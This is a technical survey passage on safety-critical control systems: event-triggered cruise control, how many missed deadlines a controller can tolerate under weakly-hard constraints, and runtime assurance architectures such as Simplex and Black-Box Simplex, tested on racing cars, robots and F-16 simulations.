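Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems*, combine event-triggered and self-triggered control. At each update, their controller looks for the longest interval over which some control input keeps the system safe for every state in a small box around the current one. It recomputes when that interval ends or the state leaves the box. This guarantees safety both at and between updates.

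They tested it on a simulated cruise control with realistic air resistance, in which the car had to stay at least 10 m behind a slower vehicle. With strong brakes, a version with a fixed interval of 0.5 seconds also worked. When the maximum braking force was 0.4 times the car's weight, as on a slippery road, the fixed version reached a state where no permitted input met its safety condition. It then braked as hard as it could but still came closer than 10 m. The adaptive version slowed down earlier and kept its distance. With even weaker brakes, it succeeded only after they raised its maximum interval from 1.6 to 3 seconds.

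Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only if a suitable input exists at every future update, and the paper leaves it to future work to determine when one does. Huang and colleagues' guarantee does not need this condition, because in the linear case the controller is already known to have a safe input from every state in the invariant set.

The adaptive method can also be slow when time is short. It tries up to 32 intervals, starting with the longest, and solves an optimisation problem for each. Each takes just under 0.01 seconds on average on the researchers' computer, so a full search could take about 0.3 seconds. The search takes longest when only the shortest interval, 0.05 seconds, is safe. Liu and colleagues suggest solving the problems in parallel, which would shorten the search if the car has enough processors.

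## Control tasks that miss deadlines: how many misses a system can stand

The cruise-control policy in the last section skips its controller only after a monitor has confirmed that a skip is safe. An overloaded processor also causes skipped steps, but at unplanned times. A controller usually runs as a periodic task, which must deliver a new command every period, for example every 20 milliseconds. If the computation finishes too late, the task has missed its deadline, and the brakes or motors don't receive the new command in time.

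Engineers traditionally rule out missed deadlines by proving that every computation finishes on time. That proof is difficult on modern hardware and wastes computing power, so some researchers instead ask how many misses a system can stand, and in what order.

### Why the longest running time is hard to find

The traditional proof needs each task's worst-case execution time, the longest the task can ever take to run. *Sciduction* (2012) explains that this time depends on the path the program takes through its code and on the state of the hardware when it starts. For example, a processor can read a value about ten times faster if it is already in the cache, a small fast memory whose contents depend on what ran before. The number of possible paths and the number of possible hardware states can both grow exponentially. On a chip with several cores, programs also delay one another when they compete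 for shared hardware. Khelassi et al. (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, describe these delays as hard to predict.

According to *On Systematic Testing for Execution-Time Analysis* (2015), an execution-time estimate can be too high if it relies on a cautious model of the hardware, and too low if the model leaves something out. A cautious estimate wastes capacity in every period. If a task normally takes 4 milliseconds but the best provable limit is 16, an engineer can fit only one such task into a 20-millisecond period, although there is usually time for five.

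Xu, Ganguli and colleagues add in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that the worst cases are extremely rare, and that companies often rely on tests and a rule-of-thumb margin, such as a 50% buffer in processor use. Ariane's 80% workload target was a similar rule.

### Limits on the pattern of misses

A hard deadline allows no misses, and a soft deadline allows any number. A weakly-hard constraint requires at least $m$ of any $k$ consecutive computations to be on time. (Some papers use $m$ for the number of misses instead.) Another version limits only the number of misses in a row. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing such systems, points out that one can still prove safety under weakly-hard constraints because they bound the misses.

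A finite automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, can list every pattern that a constraint allows. For "at least two of any three", each state records the last three outcomes, with 1 for on time and 0 for a miss:

| Last three outcomes | Next state if on time | Next state if late |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 111 | 110 |
| 110 | 101 | Violation |
| 101 | 011 | Violation |
| 011 | 111 | 110 |

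After a miss, the next two computations must be on time. Every path through the table that avoids a violation is an allowed pattern, so a program can search the patterns systematically.

### What the system does at a miss

When a result is late, the system can hold the last command or send zero. It must also either kill the unfinished computation and start a new one in the next period, or let it finish and skip the next one, in which case the eventual command is based on old measurements.

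A small example shows why neither holding nor sending zero is always better. Suppose a controller tries to keep a number $x$ at zero, and

$$x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).$$

Without control, $x$ grows by 20% per step. An on-time computation gives $u = -0.7x$, which halves $x$. If $x$ starts at 1 and the first computation is on time, $x$ falls to 0.5. If the next three computations all miss their deadlines, sending zero gives 0.6, 0.72 and 0.86, while holding the command of −0.7 gives −0.1, −0.82 and −1.68. Holding leaves $x$ closer to its target after one miss, but with each additional miss the old command pushes $x$ further past it.

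Xu and colleagues compared the policies on four systems. Two of them, an aircraft's pitch control and a small autonomous racing car, accumulate their inputs, as a car's heading accumulates steering. On both, holding the command and killing the late computation kept the system closest to its intended behaviour at every test point. Sending zero did slightly better for an electric steering system, and letting the late computation finish was never the best choice. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems* (Vreman, Cervin and Maggio, 2021) suggests that sending zero may be safer for systems that are unstable or that accumulate their inputs, but the aircraft and racing car results make this a weak guide.

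Vreman and colleagues also tested common controllers on 133 models of industrial systems. The choice of command affected performance much more than the choice between killing a late computation and letting it finish. All the models are stable without control, so the result may not hold for a system that needs constant correction.

### Stable but not safe

Suppose now that the example system sends zero at a miss, and that only one computation in three is on time. If $x$ starts at 1, two misses raise it to 1.2 and then 1.44, and an on-time step brings it down to 0.72. Each cycle multiplies $x$ by 0.72, so the system is stable. But if the safety limit on $x$ is 1.4, the system exceeds it at the second step.

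| On-time computations | Change in $x$ per cycle | Highest $x$, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | × 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 in 3 | × 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 1 in 4 | × 0.86 | 1.73 |
| 1 in 5 | × 1.04 | No limit |

This system can stand three misses in a row if the only requirement is stability, but only one if it has to stay below 1.4. The order also matters. Under the same constraint, $x$ stays below 1.4 if the on-time step comes first, going from 1 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.72. A safety analysis therefore has to consider the worst pattern that the constraint allows. It also has to consider the starting state, since two misses are harmless if $x$ starts below about 0.97. *SAW* searches for the starting states from which a system stays safe under a given constraint.

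*Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) generalises this multiplication. It assigns one factor to on-time steps and another to misses, and a system is stable if the product of the factors after $k$ steps is at most $\alpha\rho^k$, for some $\rho$ below 1. In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.90 and $\alpha$ about 1.79. Any finite $\alpha$ is enough to prove stability, but a larger $\alpha$ allows a larger temporary rise.

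### Measuring how far the system strays

Xu and colleagues therefore measure safety by deviation, the greatest distance between the system's actual path and the path it would follow with every deadline met:

$$\mathrm{Dev} = \max_{0 \le t \le H} d\big(x(t),\, x_{\text{ideal}}(t)\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance and $H$ is the number of steps considered. In the example with two misses followed by an on-time step, the deviation is 1.19, because $x$ reaches 1.44 when it should have fallen to 0.25.

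Finding the worst deviation exactly would require trying every allowed pattern, and 100 steps have about $10^{30}$ patterns of hits and misses before the constraint rules any out. Xu and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound, using methods from *Safety Analysis of Embedded Controllers under Implementation Platform Timing Uncertainties* (Hobbs, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022). The most precise method tries every allowed pattern over a short stretch, encloses the resulting states in a simple shape, and continues from that shape. Longer stretches give tighter bounds, but the running time grows exponentially with their length.

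They applied this method to the racing car, whose controller runs every 20 milliseconds and sends zero when it misses a deadline. The maximum allowed deviation was 0.01. With at most one miss in a row, the bound on the deviation was 0.0070. With at most two, it rose to 0.0169, above the limit, although the car remained stable. They tested stability with the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth per step that any allowed pattern of misses can produce. Any value below 1 means the system is stable, and the radius rose only from 0.944 to 0.959. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues had earlier applied this measure to consecutive misses in *Control-System Stability* (2020).

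The bound of 0.0169 is conservative, so the true deviation might still be acceptable. Holding the last command might also solve the problem without a faster computer, since that policy did better for this car in the comparison above.

The measure cannot determine how much deviation is safe, because that depends on the surroundings. A car that strays 20 cm from its path may be safe on an empty road but hit a wall in a narrow corridor. Xu and colleagues describe a framework called SOTERIA that puts calculated delays into a simulation of the controller, the vehicle and its surroundings, so the limit on deviation can vary with the location.

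For errors in perception, they use the size of the reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in at a given moment. Its size is the greatest distance between any two of those states. If the example controller's measurement of $x$ can be wrong by 20%, then after one step from 1, $x$ can be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64, so the set's size is 0.28. A large set means the controller has little precise control over the outcome. A small set can still be unsafe, because all of its states could be too close to an obstacle.

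### Planning the misses in advance

If each controller can stand some misses, an engineer can plan the misses so that several controllers share a processor. Xu and colleagues first find the weakly-hard constraints that keep each controller within its permitted deviation. They then combine the controllers' automata into one that also limits how many controllers run in each period. To find a schedule, they search this combined automaton for a route without violations.

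They tested this on five simulated systems that shared a 20-millisecond period, with time for only two of the five controllers to run in each period. With cautious bounds, their earlier method found no schedule at its usual setting, but a statistical version found one.

The statistical version estimates the maximum deviation from a few random miss patterns and tests the estimate on many more. If a pattern exceeds the estimate, the method raises the estimate and tests again. Xu and colleagues call the result an upper bound with 99% confidence, but the test concerns the share of patterns that stay within the bound, so a rare pattern could still exceed it. In the 2023 paper that introduced the method, Xu et al. prove that the estimate never exceeds the true maximum. It can therefore be too low but never too high, so it would be a poor safety guarantee by itself.

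The guarantee comes from a final check. A finished schedule determines every hit and miss, so the program can calculate each system's exact path and deviation. The check took 0.008 seconds for all five systems.

| System | Permitted deviation | On time at least | Statistical estimate | Cautious bound | Deviation under the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical (RC) network | 0.07 | 1 in 3 | 0.0656 | 0.0656 | 0.0092 |
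| Racing car | 0.56 | 1 in 3 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.303 |
| DC motor | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 0.0546 | 0.0546 | 0.157 |
| Car suspension | 0.8 | 1 in 3 | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| Cruise control | 0.06 | 1 in 2 | 0.0138 | 0.0712 | 0.00578 |

The cautious bounds for the suspension and the cruise control were above the permitted deviation, although the actual deviations were far below it. The DC motor's figures are inconsistent. Both papers give its deviation as 0.157, which exceeds the permitted 0.1, yet the 2023 paper reports that all five systems stayed within their limits. The value also exceeds the cautious bound, which holds for every schedule that meets the constraint. Either the number is a misprint or the schedule is unsafe for the motor.

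The statistical method took 13.5 seconds in total. The older, cautious method took 748 seconds at the setting that failed and 5,328 seconds at a more precise setting that succeeded. The statistical method therefore saved design time, but the cautious method could also find a schedule.

According to the statistical estimates, allowing missed deadlines could cut the processor time needed by the five controllers from five runs per period to about 1.45 in total. Although the final check is called "deterministic", it covers only one starting state for each system, 100 periods (two seconds), a linear model without outside disturbances, and planned runs that all finish on time.

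### Fast estimates on board, slow ones from the cloud

A result can also be late because the computation runs elsewhere. Xu and colleagues estimate a robot's state with a small neural network on the robot (the "edge") and a large one in a data centre (the "cloud"), which is more accurate but slower. The controller acts on the edge estimate as soon as it arrives. When the cloud estimate arrives, the controller switches to a weighted mix of the commands computed from the two estimates.

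Each strategy was tested in 500 simulated runs of the racing car braking to a stop. The edge network had an error of 42.53% and took 0.02 seconds. The cloud network had an error of 21.08% and took 0.1 seconds, plus 0.1 seconds for transmission. The average error relative to the ideal path was 113.57 with the edge network alone, 41.04 with the cloud alone and 27.38 with both.

Combining the networks was not always best. With a faster edge network and a cloud delay of 0.02 seconds, the cloud network alone had an error of 21.36, compared with 24.23 for the combination. With a delay of 0.04 seconds, the cloud network's error doubled to 42.66, while the combination's error rose only slightly, to 24.85. The delay at which the combination became better varied widely with the accuracy of the two networks.

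These scores are averages, so they do not show the worst moment of a run. They also divide each error by the ideal value, which exaggerates errors when the car's ideal speed is near zero. Xu and colleagues chose the weights in the mix to minimise this same score, which favours the combination.

If all computing must happen on board, it matters which estimates get the larger networks. In another simulated racing test, three networks estimated the track's width, the car's sideways position and its heading. Using a medium-sized network for the width and small ones for the other two took 114 kB in total and gave an average deviation of 0.0531. Using a small network for the width and large ones for the other two took 408 kB and gave a higher average deviation of 0.0686.

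### When misses come in bursts

All these results depend on the misses following the assumed constraint. Suppose a task misses 1% of its deadlines. If the misses were independent, ten in a row would almost never happen. If they come in bursts of ten, there is a burst every 1,000 periods, or every 20 seconds for a task with a 20-millisecond period. In the worked example, ten misses in a row multiply $x$ by about 6.2.

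Bursts of misses are a realistic concern because whatever delays one computation often delays the next. Vreman and colleagues list hardware resets, lost network connections, changes of operating mode and attacks among the causes. They cite a survey of industry practitioners in which a significant percentage work with systems that can miss more than ten deadlines in a row. *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems* (Akesson, Nasri and colleagues, 2021) reports that the survey had 120 respondents. Misses may also coincide with danger, since a crowded street can give perception software more to process just when the car needs to react quickly.

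*Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) derives the miss pattern instead of assuming it. It simulates the processor's schedule over its full repeating cycle and records which deadlines each task misses. This captures correlations that the schedule causes, but the simulation needs the tasks' running times, which are hard to bound. With a planned schedule like the one for the five controllers, the planned misses are also known in advance, but unexpected overruns are not. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) adds that the guarantees from scheduling analysis often do not match the constraints that control analysis can handle.

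Vreman and colleagues instead use a constraint that allows a burst of up to a given number of consecutive misses, provided that a minimum number of on-time computations follows. They applied it to a pendulum that a motor balances upright. With some combinations of burst and recovery lengths, the pendulum was stable if the pattern repeated exactly but not if the lengths varied, so a test with one regular pattern could wrongly suggest that the system is robust. They also calculate when performance returns to normal, which can be much later than the first on-time computation.

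*Deadline-Miss-Adaptive Controller Implementation for Real-Time Control Systems* (Vreman, Mandrioli and Cervin) describes a controller that changes its parameters according to how many deadlines it has just missed, to make up for the lost updates. This improves recovery after a burst of misses, but the system still receives no new commands during the burst.

Each of these replies still needs a limit on how long a burst can last. A runtime monitor can detect when a burst exceeds that limit, because the automaton only has to store the last few outcomes. But the warning may come too late. In the worked example, the safe constraint is one on-time computation in every two, so a second miss in a row violates it. By the time the monitor reports the violation, $x$ is already heading for 1.44. To keep $x$ below 1.4, a fallback would have to take over after the first miss.

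## Runtime assurance in aircraft and robot teams: a fallback when the answer is late or unsafe

Holding the old command or sending zero after a missed deadline is safe only for a limited number of misses. Runtime assurance replaces these defaults with a fallback that accounts for the vehicle's situation. A monitor hands control to the fallback before the system can break a safety limit, whether the main controller's answer is late, missing or wrong.

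### The Simplex architecture

Most runtime assurance follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, presents it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that must sort a list correctly and should be fast. An engineer has verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a faster, more complicated one. The system runs the fast program first and starts a timer. The fast program may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. When it finishes, a simple check goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the list is out of order or the timer runs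 out, the slow program sorts it instead.

The system treats a late answer like a wrong one. The fallback also needs time to run, so the timer that triggers it has to leave enough. If an answer is due in 100 milliseconds and the slower fallback program takes 60, the timer has to run out within 40.

On a vehicle, the fast program becomes the advanced controller and the slow one the baseline controller. A decision module chooses between them. It usually can't check that a steering command is correct the way it could check a sorted list, so it checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the command. According to Yang, Islam and colleagues, a key step in designing the switch is to find the states from which the baseline controller can always recover. These states form an invariant set for that controller.

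Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### When to switch, and when to switch back

The first section's example of a robot on a landing shows how early the decision module has to act. The baseline controller brakes at 2 m/s². The module checks the robot's state every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the advanced controller may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². A robot moving at 2 m/s could travel 0.21 m and reach 2.2 m/s before the next check. It would then need 1.21 m to stop, so the module has to switch to the baseline controller once the edge is 1.42 m away.

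After 0.1 seconds of braking, the robot is moving at 1.8 m/s and is 1.23 m from the edge. At that speed the condition requires only 1.19 m, so the module could return control to the advanced controller. If that controller accelerates, the robot is soon back at 2 m/s, 1.04 m from the edge, and the module has to brake again. The robot stays on the landing, but its motion is jerky, and on some vehicles frequent switching can cause instability.

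One remedy is to wait before returning control to the advanced controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested Simplex on one-tenth-scale model racing cars. After a switch to the fallback, the advanced controller regained control only after proposing safe commands for 30 control periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds. The robot on the landing would have stopped half a second before such a wait ended.

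Another remedy is a separate condition for switching back. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, a NASA paper on unmanned aircraft, Slagel, White and colleagues require a proof that this second condition permits a return only when the original switching condition also permits the advanced controller to run. In one example, an aircraft moves sideways to avoid an oncoming one and returns to its normal controller only when the other aircraft is a set distance behind it.

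### Black-Box Simplex: a checked way out before every command

Traditional Simplex needs a baseline controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers can compute such a controller for linear systems with linear limits, but have no direct method for nonlinear ones. Their architecture therefore lets both controllers be unverified, and checks each fallback while the system runs. At every step:

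1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller adds follow-up commands that should bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module predicts what the whole sequence would do. It accepts the sequence only if the system stays within its limits throughout, and would stay within them if the last command were repeated forever.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in the module's memory. Otherwise, the module keeps the old one.
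5. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the system keeps repeating it.

In a small example, a robot must stop within 6 m. At the start of each one-second step, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 m/s or hold it, and it moves at the resulting speed for the rest of the step. It starts with the stored sequence "slow down, hold".

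| Step | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) | Proposal | Result of the check | Command carried out | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Speed up | Safe, could stop at 3 m | Speed up | Slow down, slow down, hold |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Speed up | Unsafe, would stop at 8 m | Slow down | Slow down, hold |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Hold | No result in time | Slow down | Hold |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | Speed up | Safe, could stop at 4 m | Speed up | Slow down, hold |

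The proposal in step 3 was safe, since the robot could still have stopped at 4 m. The check finished late, so the robot stopped at 3 m instead and lost a little time. The result would have been the same if the advanced controller had crashed or the baseline controller had produced nonsense. In step 4, the advanced controller regained control as soon as one of its proposals passed the check, without a separate rule for switching back.

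The safety proof is an induction over these steps. The stored sequence is safe at the start. After its first command is carried out, the rest of the sequence is safe from the next state, and the module replaces the sequence only with another that has passed the check. The proof holds whatever the two controllers do, provided that the check is correct, the model is accurate and disturbances stay within their bounds. The receding-horizon planner in the first section stays safe in the same way, by having a braking plan ready before it starts to search.

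Late answers are harmless only if some component still sends the stored commands on time. This component only has to read the next entry in a list, but it must keep running when a controller freezes. Mehmood and colleagues suggest limiting each component's running time and putting the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the rest of the system.

A module that rejects every proposal also satisfies the safety theorem, so a second theorem covers performance. The advanced controller is always in control if a safe continuation exists after every command it proposes, the baseline controller always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence. Real components only approximate the last two conditions, so the fallback will sometimes run unnecessarily.

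### Robots that swap places

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start at rest around a circle with a radius of 10 units and have to reach the opposite side. Their direct paths all cross in the middle. Both controllers use MPC, as the cruise control did. The advanced controller steers the robots towards their targets, while the baseline controller sends them outwards, away from one another. Neither guarantees a minimum distance between robots, and the researchers made both less reliable by cutting their calculations short.

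The module checks that every pair of robots stays at least 1.7 units apart during the sequence. It also checks that at the end, when the robots stop accelerating, the straight paths ahead of them do not cross.

With seven robots, the baseline controller produced an unsafe sequence at step 11. The module rejected it, and the robots followed the stored sequence out safely. With 12 robots, the module rejected ten proposals and ran stored commands instead. All the robots still reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724.

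The final test can accept an unsafe ending. Suppose that when the sequence ends, one robot is moving north at 0.01 units per second, and another, 3 units to its west and 0.5 to its south, is moving east at 1.5 units per second. Their paths never cross, but two seconds later the robots are only about half a unit apart. The baseline controller makes such an ending unlikely because it sends robots outwards, but the safety theorem requires a test that always rejects it. Calculating each pair's closest future approach would fix this with little extra work.

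In a separate test, the researchers timed the check when the robots' states are uncertain, which requires the module to calculate the robots' reachable set at each step. For seven robots, this took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop with measurement errors and 2 milliseconds with a disturbance at every step. Each control step lasts 300 milliseconds, so the check used less than 1% of the available time. The MPC calculations take additional time, but if they are late, the robots follow the stored sequence.

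### Groups of F-16s

The second case study simulates groups of F-16 fighters, again starting around a circle. The advanced controller flies each aircraft straight towards a waypoint on the far side, which would cause a collision in the middle.

The baseline controller uses neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises one aircraft how to turn to avoid another. The system's original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes, so earlier researchers had compressed it into the networks, with some loss of accuracy. Mehmood and colleagues applied the networks to larger groups by having each aircraft follow the advice about its closest neighbour, although nobody had proved that this would work.

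Every two seconds, the module simulates the proposed sequence. It accepts the sequence if the aircraft stay within their flight limits and at least 1,500 feet apart, and if they end up in nearly level flight, with every pair moving farther apart for several seconds. The initial stored sequence has every aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone (ft) | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
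|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With three and 15 aircraft, the architecture prevented failures of the networks. With four, the aircraft were safe with or without it, but they took much wider detours under the networks alone. For the aircraft, the researchers report separation distances but not how often the stored sequence ran.

The 15-aircraft model has 240 variables, far too many for the grid methods mentioned in the cruise-control section to compute an invariant set. The module doesn't need one because it only has to check one sequence at a time. It checks each sequence with a single simulation that leaves out wind and measurement errors, so the extra half foot in the last row provides no margin against either. Protection against them comes from the 1,500-foot limit, which is three times the distance that defines a near mid-air collision.

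The simulation might be too slow for the largest group, which has 15 aircraft. It runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor simulating all 15 in turn would cover about seven seconds of flight in each two-second period. That might not be long enough for a manoeuvre that has to turn the aircraft and then show them separating for several seconds. If every check was late, the aircraft would still be safe but would keep circling indefinitely.

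### Starting the check from where the vehicle will be

The theorem for Black-Box Simplex assumes that measuring, planning and checking take no time. On a real vehicle, the state has changed by the time the check finishes, so a sequence that was safe from the measured state may not be safe from the current one.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes an established solution. The engineer allots a fixed time to the computation. The software then calculates every state the vehicle could reach during that time and starts the check from this set. If the check doesn't finish in the allotted time, the vehicle continues with its previous safe solution or carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

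Suppose a robot is moving at 2 m/s, knows its position to within 5 cm, and is subject to disturbances that can change its acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s². If the check is allowed 0.1 seconds, the robot will travel 0.2 m in that time, give or take about 5 cm, and its speed will be at most 2.05 m/s. With brakes that slow it at 2 m/s², it needs up to about 1.3 m to stop, measured from its position when the check began. If the check is allowed 0.5 seconds, the robot needs up to about 2.4 m. Most of the increase is the distance travelled during the check, but the wider range of possible speeds adds more than 0.2 m. Allowing more time can make the check's prediction more precise, but the check must then cover a larger set of starting states.

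Kochdumper and colleagues offer this procedure as an option but do not test it separately. Their own system is a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command to the nearest safe one. In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, a learned driving policy had ten collisions without the filter and none with it, and reached its goal slightly more often with the filter. The calculation took 0.043 seconds on average, and the car replanned every 0.4 seconds.

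However, the filter looked only 0.8 seconds ahead, and a car that avoids collisions for that long may still be unable to avoid one afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that lasting safety requires either a fail-safe planner that can take over or plans that always end in a safe stop.

### How long a car can follow its plan

A vehicle can also use its stored fallback to work out how long it can go without computing a new one. An earlier planner in Magdici and Althoff's *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* always kept an emergency manoeuvre available that could stop the car without a collision. It computed a new manoeuvre at every time step, which takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary.

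Magdici, Ye and Althoff, in *Determining the Maximum Time Horizon for Vehicles to Safely Follow a Trajectory*, instead calculate the last moment on the planned route at which such a manoeuvre still exists. Their method first predicts every place that the surrounding vehicles could occupy without breaking traffic rules. It then takes three steps:

1. It finds the time at which the planned route first runs into one of those places. The car can't safely follow the plan beyond this point.
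2. It works backwards to find the last moment at which braking along the route would stop the car before that point. Following the plan until then is certainly safe.
3. It searches between these two times for the last moment at which any emergency manoeuvre works, including one that steers around the obstacle. It tests the midpoint, discards half the interval and repeats.

The search works because a manoeuvre available later is also available earlier, if the car follows the plan until the manoeuvre begins. If the software fails to find a manoeuvre that exists, the time limit will be shorter than necessary, which is an error on the safe side.

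The researchers tested the method in simulation, with surrounding traffic recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. In one scenario, the car could follow its plan for 2 seconds and, after new measurements, for another 1.4 seconds. The method had to compute seven emergency manoeuvres in total, compared with 95 for the earlier planner. In a scenario with three other vehicles, it computed eight instead of 56. These figures overstate the saving in computation, because each search for a manoeuvre may have to solve several planning problems. The paper gives no running times.

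Like the D3 driving software, the method allows less time as the car gets closer to other vehicles, but its limit holds for anything the traffic rules allow them to do, not only for their predicted paths. It does not protect against someone who breaks the rules, and it might not cover someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, as in Tempe. It also ignores vehicles behind the car, on the grounds that each driver has to avoid those ahead. The method assumes the car can brake at 10 m/s², slightly more than the 0.92 g (about 9.0 m/s²) that police measured in Tempe.

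### Proving the monitor correct

In every version of Simplex, safety depends on the part that decides when to switch. Slagel and colleagues wrote a general model of Simplex in PVS, a program for writing mathematical proofs and checking them by computer. The advanced controller can remain a black box, apart from assumptions such as a maximum speed. To show that a particular system is safe, an engineer has to prove three things:

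1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the switching condition allows the advanced controller to run or the fallback can take over.
2. If the advanced controller runs for no longer than the interval between two checks, the system stays safe, and at the end one of the same two options holds.
3. Once the fallback takes over, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The second requirement connects the proof to computing time, because checking less often gives the advanced controller longer to cause trouble. In the example with the oncoming aircraft, the fallback accelerates sideways at a rate $A$ until the two aircraft are a distance $D$ apart in that direction. This takes $\sqrt{2D/A}$ seconds. If the monitor checks at least every $\tau$ seconds and neither aircraft flies faster than $V$, the fallback has to start while the distance between them is still at least

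$$D + 2V\left(\tau + \sqrt{\frac{2D}{A}}\right).$$

With $D$ = 50 m, $A$ = 4 m/s², $V$ = 20 m/s and a check every 0.5 seconds, this comes to 270 m. Each additional second between checks adds 40 m.

In another example, one drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While working on the proof, the researchers discovered that it required $\tau$, the interval between checks, to be no longer than the time the follower takes to brake from its highest speed to its lowest.

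The switching distance printed for this example appears to be wrong. Suppose both drones fly at 5 to 15 m/s, the follower brakes at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks every 0.5 seconds. In the worst case, the follower gains 5 m on the leader before the next check and another 25 m while braking, so it needs 30 m on top of the minimum gap. The printed formula gives 24.75 m, and an even shorter distance if the monitor checks less often, because it subtracts the effect of braking over the whole period, including the delay before braking starts. This is probably a misprint, since the computer checked the formula in the proof files and not the copy in the paper. A monitor programmed with the printed formula would still be unsafe, even though the proof is valid.

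LeanSafeHRC is a monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid (2026) wrote it in Lean 4, a language for both programs and proofs, so the theorems are about the same code that runs. This avoids errors from copying between the two. The monitor uses the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, and any emergency signal to assign one of four risk levels. Each level has its own response: continue, slow down, make a protective stop or make an emergency stop.

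Rashid proves that the monitor always chooses a response that its policy permits, lets the robot continue normally only when the risk level is "safe", and always picks the mildest permitted response. These theorems follow almost directly from the table that links risk levels to responses. They rule out programming mistakes but don't show that a person is safe. The proof doesn't cover how measurements reach the monitor, and whoever installs the monitor has to choose the thresholds. Rashid has tested the monitor on seven written scenarios but not yet on a physical robot.

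An old distance reading can cause the wrong response. Suppose the monitor triggers a protective stop at 0.6 m and a lower speed at 1.2 m. A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, and the distance reading is 0.3 seconds old. The monitor slows the robot, which is correct for the reading of 1 m, but the person is only 0.55 m away and the robot should be stopping. The thresholds would have to include the distance that people and robots cover during sensing and computing, as in the stopping formulas of the first section.

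### The aviation standard

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers runtime assurance for aircraft systems with functions too complex for the usual certification methods, such as those that use machine learning. Developers who follow it place such a function inside a Simplex-type architecture, in which a trusted monitor can switch to a trusted recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The evidence for safety then depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. NASA has also published guidance. Slagel and colleagues present their proofs as a contribution to the same effort, but acknowledge that industrial use involves many difficulties they do not address.

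### Caution and false alarms

A monitor that allows for every possible disturbance may hardly ever let the advanced controller drive. Musau and colleagues measured this with their racing cars. Their monitor predicts every state the car could reach in the next second if it held the proposed command, and switches to the fallback if the car would touch an obstacle in any of them. When the monitor had the car's exact position and an exact model, the advanced controller drove 80% of the time. When the model's parameters were uncertain by 40%, the share fell to 37%. When the car had to estimate its own position, the same 40% uncertainty reduced the share from 77% to 18%, and 45% uncertainty reduced it to below 2%.

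More computation can remove some of this caution. The cars' monitor is an anytime algorithm that starts with a rough prediction and repeats it in finer steps while time remains. Every prediction contains all the states that the model allows, and later predictions contain fewer impossible states. Stopping early can therefore cause a false alarm but not a missed hazard, a guarantee that most anytime algorithms lack. Only better measurements, however, can reduce uncertainty about the car or its position.

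The monitor had 25 milliseconds for each decision. On the cars' own computer, it missed this deadline in at most 0.03% of cases. With a 10-millisecond deadline, it missed in up to 1.6% of cases. It missed deadlines because the cars used an ordinary operating system and the monitor had to finish each prediction it started. Unlike Black-Box Simplex, this design stores no checked manoeuvre for the car to follow while it waits for a late result.

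Many of the monitor's alarms did not precede a crash. In one set of simulated races without a fallback, it classed 29% of a controller's commands as unsafe, although the car never collided. A car approaching a bend would hit the wall if it held its steering for a full second, but a competent controller turns before then. Black-Box Simplex avoids such false alarms by checking a command together with its follow-up, so it would allow the approach as long as the car could still brake or turn in time.

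### When the fallback causes the accident

Musau and colleagues used a cautious version of an existing racing controller as their fallback, and did not verify it. It drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops when an obstacle is within half a metre. They tested it in simulation with three advanced controllers, at several speeds and with different numbers of obstacles and opponents. Across all settings, adding the monitor and fallback reduced the number of runs with a collision from 81 in 180 to 22.

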